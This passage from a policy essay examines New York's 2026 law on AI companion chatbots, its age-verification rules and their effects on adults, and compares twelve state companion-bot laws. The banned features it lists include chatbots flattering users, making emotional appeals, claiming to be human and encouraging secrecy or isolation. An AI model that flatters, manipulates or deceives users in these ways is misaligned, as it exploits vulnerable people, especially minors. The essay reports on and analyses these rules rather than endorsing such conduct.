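New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's new chatbot act on October 28, 2026. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said that minors would no longer have chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (Gioino, 2026) quotes her as saying there had been "too many tragic incidents". A New York State Senate announcement gives a similar reason for the bill. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, wrote the bill with the state attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

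New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines twelve features as unsafe:

1. suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
2. stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them
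4. flattery or sycophancy
5. raising the user's emotions without being asked
6. using health information or personal matters that the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
7. deceiving minors about its being a machine without feelings
8. any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation
9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
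10. encouraging the user to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help
11. putting the user's engagement ahead of safety
12. sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material

The flirtatious companion has at least four of these. It tells its user that it missed her, which suggests emotions and may also be an emotional appeal. It acts as her romantic partner, and it remembers what she told it the day before.

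The act covers companions and any other generative AI system that keeps up a conversation and adapts to what the user writes, except customer service bots, narrow technical tools and systems businesses use internally. ChatGPT is almost certainly included. Read literally, the third item would stop a chatbot from answering a teenager who asked which of two films it liked better. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might decide that even a friendly style is too close to flattery.

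### What the act does to adults

The act's heading mentions only minors, but its prohibition also affects adults. A company may provide the twelve features to a user in New York only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and found that they aren't a minor. Ticking a box to say you are 40 isn't enough, because companies may accept a user's word only when the user claims to be under 18. The act therefore makes the features unavailable to adults by default but allows companies to provide them after an age check, while prohibiting them for minors.

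Most other companion laws, by contrast, protect minors only when the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Adults will often notice no difference under those laws.

New York's legislators tried to limit the intrusion. Until the attorney general's more detailed rules are in force, a company must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must also delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it. This resembles the plain brown wrapping that Dworkin wanted to allow for mail-order pornography. But a company could still meet the requirement with a face scan, which needs no government identification and isn't anonymous. Someone who would be ashamed if anybody learned about her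 companion may prefer to give it up.

Some adults will also fail the check. Suppose that 200,000 adults in New York use a companion service, and that the first method wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. Then 20,000 have to try a second method. If that also rejects 10 per cent, 2,000 adults lose companions that the law allows them to have. The number could be higher, because the two errors aren't independent. A 19-year-old with a young face and no driving licence might fail both.

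The act could also affect adults who would easily pass an age check. A small company may find it cheaper to remove the features for everyone in New York than to run several kinds of check. Adults in China lost their companions even though the ban on AI partners covered only minors.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes age checks for all users. Ambrose proposes instead that parents switch on a "child flag" once on each device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block users who had it. Adults would not have to do or reveal anything. But the flag protects only children whose parents set it up, and the children most at risk from a chatbot may well be those whose parents are least attentive. New York's age checks protect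 those children better, at the expense of some convenience and privacy for adults. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the checks work, which nobody can know before January.

### What the twelve state laws share

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The New York law counted here predates the act that Hochul signed in October.

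All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to direct users who show these signs to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors, which generally include blocking sexually explicit content, giving parents controls, and preventing chatbots from making young users emotionally dependent. Connecticut's law is the strictest and forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions.

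A few provisions limit what adults can have. Washington requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, while several other states have such a rule only for minors. The rule prevents deception, but it could also cover role-play. If the woman asked her companion to play a human character who insists that he is real, she would not be deceived. The rule might still apply, depending largely on whether a court counted a line in a story as an express claim.

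Several states also bar companies from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, and at least eight further laws deal only with mental health chatbots. Colorado extends the ban to other professions, including dietitians and lawyers. An adult in Colorado who wants an AI to play her attorney may therefore have to use one that gives legal information without claiming to be a lawyer.

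The reasons given for these measures are mostly about users.

| Measure | What it means for adults | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's act of October 2026 | An age check before they can have the twelve features | Deaths and other harm among children | Protection of the user |
| New York's earlier law | Regular notices during long conversations | Protecting New Yorkers from "digital harm" | Protection of the user |
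| Bans on posing as a professional | No chatbot that presents itself as a therapist or, in Colorado, a lawyer | Users may trust such advice too much | Protection of the user |
| OpenAI's limit on tailored political content | No messages aimed at particular people | Large-scale political targeting | Harm to others |

The reason given for New York's earlier law, which has applied to users of all ages since November 2025, comes from a state announcement that Flack Broadcasting carried. None of the measures in the table rests openly on the view that talking to an AI companion is degrading or immoral. Legislators may have motives they don't mention, and some who voted for New York's act may find AI romance distasteful. The act's wording is only weak evidence of that. Neither preventing suicide nor distaste for romance explains why a chatbot shouldn't tell a teenager which film it prefers. The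 drafters most likely wanted to remove everything that makes a chatbot seem like a person, and wrote the list broadly to be safe.

Harm to people other than the user gets much less attention. Several of the twelve laws extend their crisis procedures to users who may be violent towards others. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and has a separate category for harm to others. Michigan's Senate Bill 760, which has passed one chamber, is in both that category and the one for humanised or emotional systems. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, but over its treatment of users. ABC News reports that they accuse it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

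These laws would give the husband, the sister and the teacher little support for their objections unless the user were a child. Parents get controls over a minor's chatbot, but an adult's relatives do not. New York's attorney general will run a website where anyone can report a suspected violation of the new act. The man in another city could use it to report a company that let the woman have her companion without checking her age, but he would have no grounds for complaint if she had passed the check.
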